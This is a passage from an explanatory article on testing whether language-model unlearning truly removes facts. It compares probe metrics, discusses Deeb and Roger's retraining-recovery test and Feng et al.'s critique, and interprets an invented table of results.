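| ROUGE-L on ordinary questions | Yes | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Multiple choice | Yes | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Truth ratios compared with a reference model | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| DCUE | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

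Text overlap was stable but inexact. If the best ROUGE-L score is 0 and the worst is 1, the reference model scored 0.34 and the model with all the facts scored 0.43. The offset of 0.34 would not matter if the tester knew about it, but a gap of only 0.09 makes it hard to tell partial forgetting from none. Multiple choice was more exact but less stable. If the worst possible score is 100%, its negative exactness implies that the model with all the facts picked the right option only 58% of the time.

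Miao et al. and Chen et al. both found that comparing a model's truth ratios with a reference model's separated taught from untaught models almost perfectly, but that this metric was among the less stable ones.

However, their two kinds of robustness aren't interchangeable. In this part of the experiment, Miao and colleagues used the reference model as the unlearned model. That model had no hidden facts that could return, so their figures show only whether unrelated training changes the score.

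DCUE's perfect record also needs some discounting, and not only because its developers ran the test. DCUE produces a p-value, which was 1 for the reference model and about 10⁻³³ for the model with all the facts when the forget set was 10% of the data. The six unlearning methods they tried all scored between 10⁻³³ and 10⁻²⁹. A metric can separate the two extremes perfectly and still reveal little about the models in between, which are the ones people want to test.

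### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a test that tries to undo suppression instead of looking for a question that gets around it:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone work out one another, and divide them into five groups of 157.
2. Unlearn all five groups.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on multiple-choice questions about four of the groups, with the right answers.
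4. Ask it about the fifth group.

If the model has merely learned to withhold this kind of fact, the retraining may reverse the habit, and the untouched fifth group will come back too. If the facts are gone, learning the other four groups shouldn't help. Deeb and Roger define

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

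with both accuracies measured on the fifth group. They used Llama 3 8B and three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case where unlearning had cost at most 5% of retain-set accuracy.

The formula doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores about 70%. Correcting for guessing lowers the recovery rate to 83%. Without the correction, a model that had lost every fact would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 31%. The rates below 35% that Deeb and Roger found for two of the methods on their invented birthdays may therefore mean that almost nothing survived. They suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of training are less deeply embedded and easier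 to remove.

They also checked that the test can detect facts that are certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the upper half, which left the lower half unchanged. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

A model that seems to have lost everything, such as one that writes gibberish, can still hold the facts. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until retain-set accuracy fell to 25%, the level of guessing, yet retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

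This test works only if the groups are independent. Otherwise the model could deduce test answers from the retraining questions, just as it could name Carl's grandmother from the facts about Ann and Ben. Deeb and Roger therefore removed WMDP questions that drew on the same information, and sorted MMLU into broad subjects with little in common. They acknowledge that such sets are hard to build and that the test is unsuited to skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest.

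A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the others.

### Could the test have taught the answers?

Feng and colleagues object that tests of this kind can put information into a model that is then mistaken for knowledge the model had kept. Besides the TOFU experiment described earlier, they give an example that only adds text to the prompt. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology answers until it had memorised them, then used that copy to search for a prefix to put before each question. The prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, though that model had never undergone unlearning. They conclude that the prefix carried knowledge into the model, but it may also have helped a small model handle the question format.

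Their remedy is to limit how much information a test adds and to report that amount as an "injection budget". The smaller the budget, the harder it is to attribute a large recovery to the model learning the answers from the test. They cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which retraining on five retain-set examples raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples are very unlikely to contain the answers to some 400 other questions.

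By that standard, Deeb and Roger's budget is large. The answers to 628 four-option questions amount to 1,256 bits, while the answers to the 157 test questions need only 314. But only bits that concern the test questions matter, and if the groups are independent, there are none. Their control on birthdays measures this directly, and a model that had never learned the birthdays stayed near chance.

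The researchers couldn't run that control for the facts behind the 88% figure, because any model they might have used had already been trained on those facts. For those facts, independence depends on the researchers' filtering. Cues shared between questions might account for a few points of recovery, but they would have to be very strong to restore accuracy on hundreds of exact dates to nearly its original level.

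Feng and colleagues found that models tended to need fewer examples to regain their accuracy when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data, so a tester who retrains in only one format may miss facts the model has retained. In their experiments, retraining also restored letter scores more fully than text scores, so an 88% recovery on multiple-choice questions may not mean that the model can write the answers. They recommend reporting results for every format side by side.

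### Reading a full set of results

Such a report might look like this for an invented model. A developer teaches the model the birthplaces of 400 made-up people. Each birthplace is drawn at random from a list of 60 real towns, five in each of 12 countries. The developer then unlearns 200 of the birthplaces. The reference model learned only the other 200, which form the retain set. All figures except the truth ratios are percentages of right answers.

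| Probe | Original | Unlearned | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, original wording | 96 | 4 | 2 |
| Written answer, any of ten paraphrases | 98 | 31 | 9 |
| Multiple choice, towns in the same country | 97 | 41 | 26 |
| Multiple choice, towns from the whole list | 99 | 78 | 27 |
| Median truth ratio, false towns in the same country | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Multi-hop: which river runs through the person's birthplace? | 70 | 25 | 6 |
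| Same-country multiple choice, after retraining on the other half of the forget set | 98 | 84 | 30 |
| Retain set, written answer | 95 | 71 | 95 |
| Retain set, multiple choice | 97 | 93 | 97 |

The model gives 4% of the birthplaces when asked in the original wording and 31% in response to at least one paraphrase. Ten attempts give more chances to guess correctly, but the reference model had the same ten and reached only 9%. The paraphrase result is therefore the more trustworthy one here, and the low score in the original wording reflects how the developer trained the model to forget.

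The model scores 15 points above the reference model when the wrong options are towns in the same country, and 51 points above when they come from the whole list. The first result suggests that it can identify about a fifth of the exact towns. Both results can be correct if the model still knows the country for many people whose town it can't pick out.

**The truth ratio against multiple choice.** The median truth ratio nearly matches the reference model's, which suggests that unlearning succeeded, but a median can't show what happened to a fifth of the facts. Suppose the largest gap between the two models' cumulative truth-ratio distributions is 0.20. With 200 questions, a gap that large clearly fails the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so the full set of ratios supports the multiple-choice result.

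On the multi-hop questions, the unlearned model names the right river for 25% of the people, while on the direct questions it names the right town for 4%. The original model named the right river for only 70%, so the unlearned model has kept about 30% of the original's lead over the reference model. Some of that may come from knowing the person's country and naming its best-known river. The tester could check by asking the river question about people whose birth towns the model never learned, with the country stated in the prompt.

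**Written versus multiple-choice answers on the retain set.** The model's score fell 24 points on written answers but only 4 on multiple choice, so it still holds most of the retained birthplaces but often fails to write them. The same damage must have lowered its written score on the forget set. That damage alone would have reduced the score to about 72%, so most of the drop to 4% is specific to the forgotten people.

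**Retraining against everything else.** After retraining on half of the forgotten birthplaces, the model picks the right town for 84% of the other half, even when all the options are in the same country. The reference model reaches 30% after the same retraining, so the unlearned model has regained 54 of the 68 points (79%) between the reference and the original. For most of these people, then, the model had kept the whole birthplace, although the earlier probes seemed to show that only the country remained. This conclusion depends on the reference model's low score. If it had also scored 84%, that would have meant that the retraining or the options revealed the answers, and the unlearned model's score would not have shown what it had kept.
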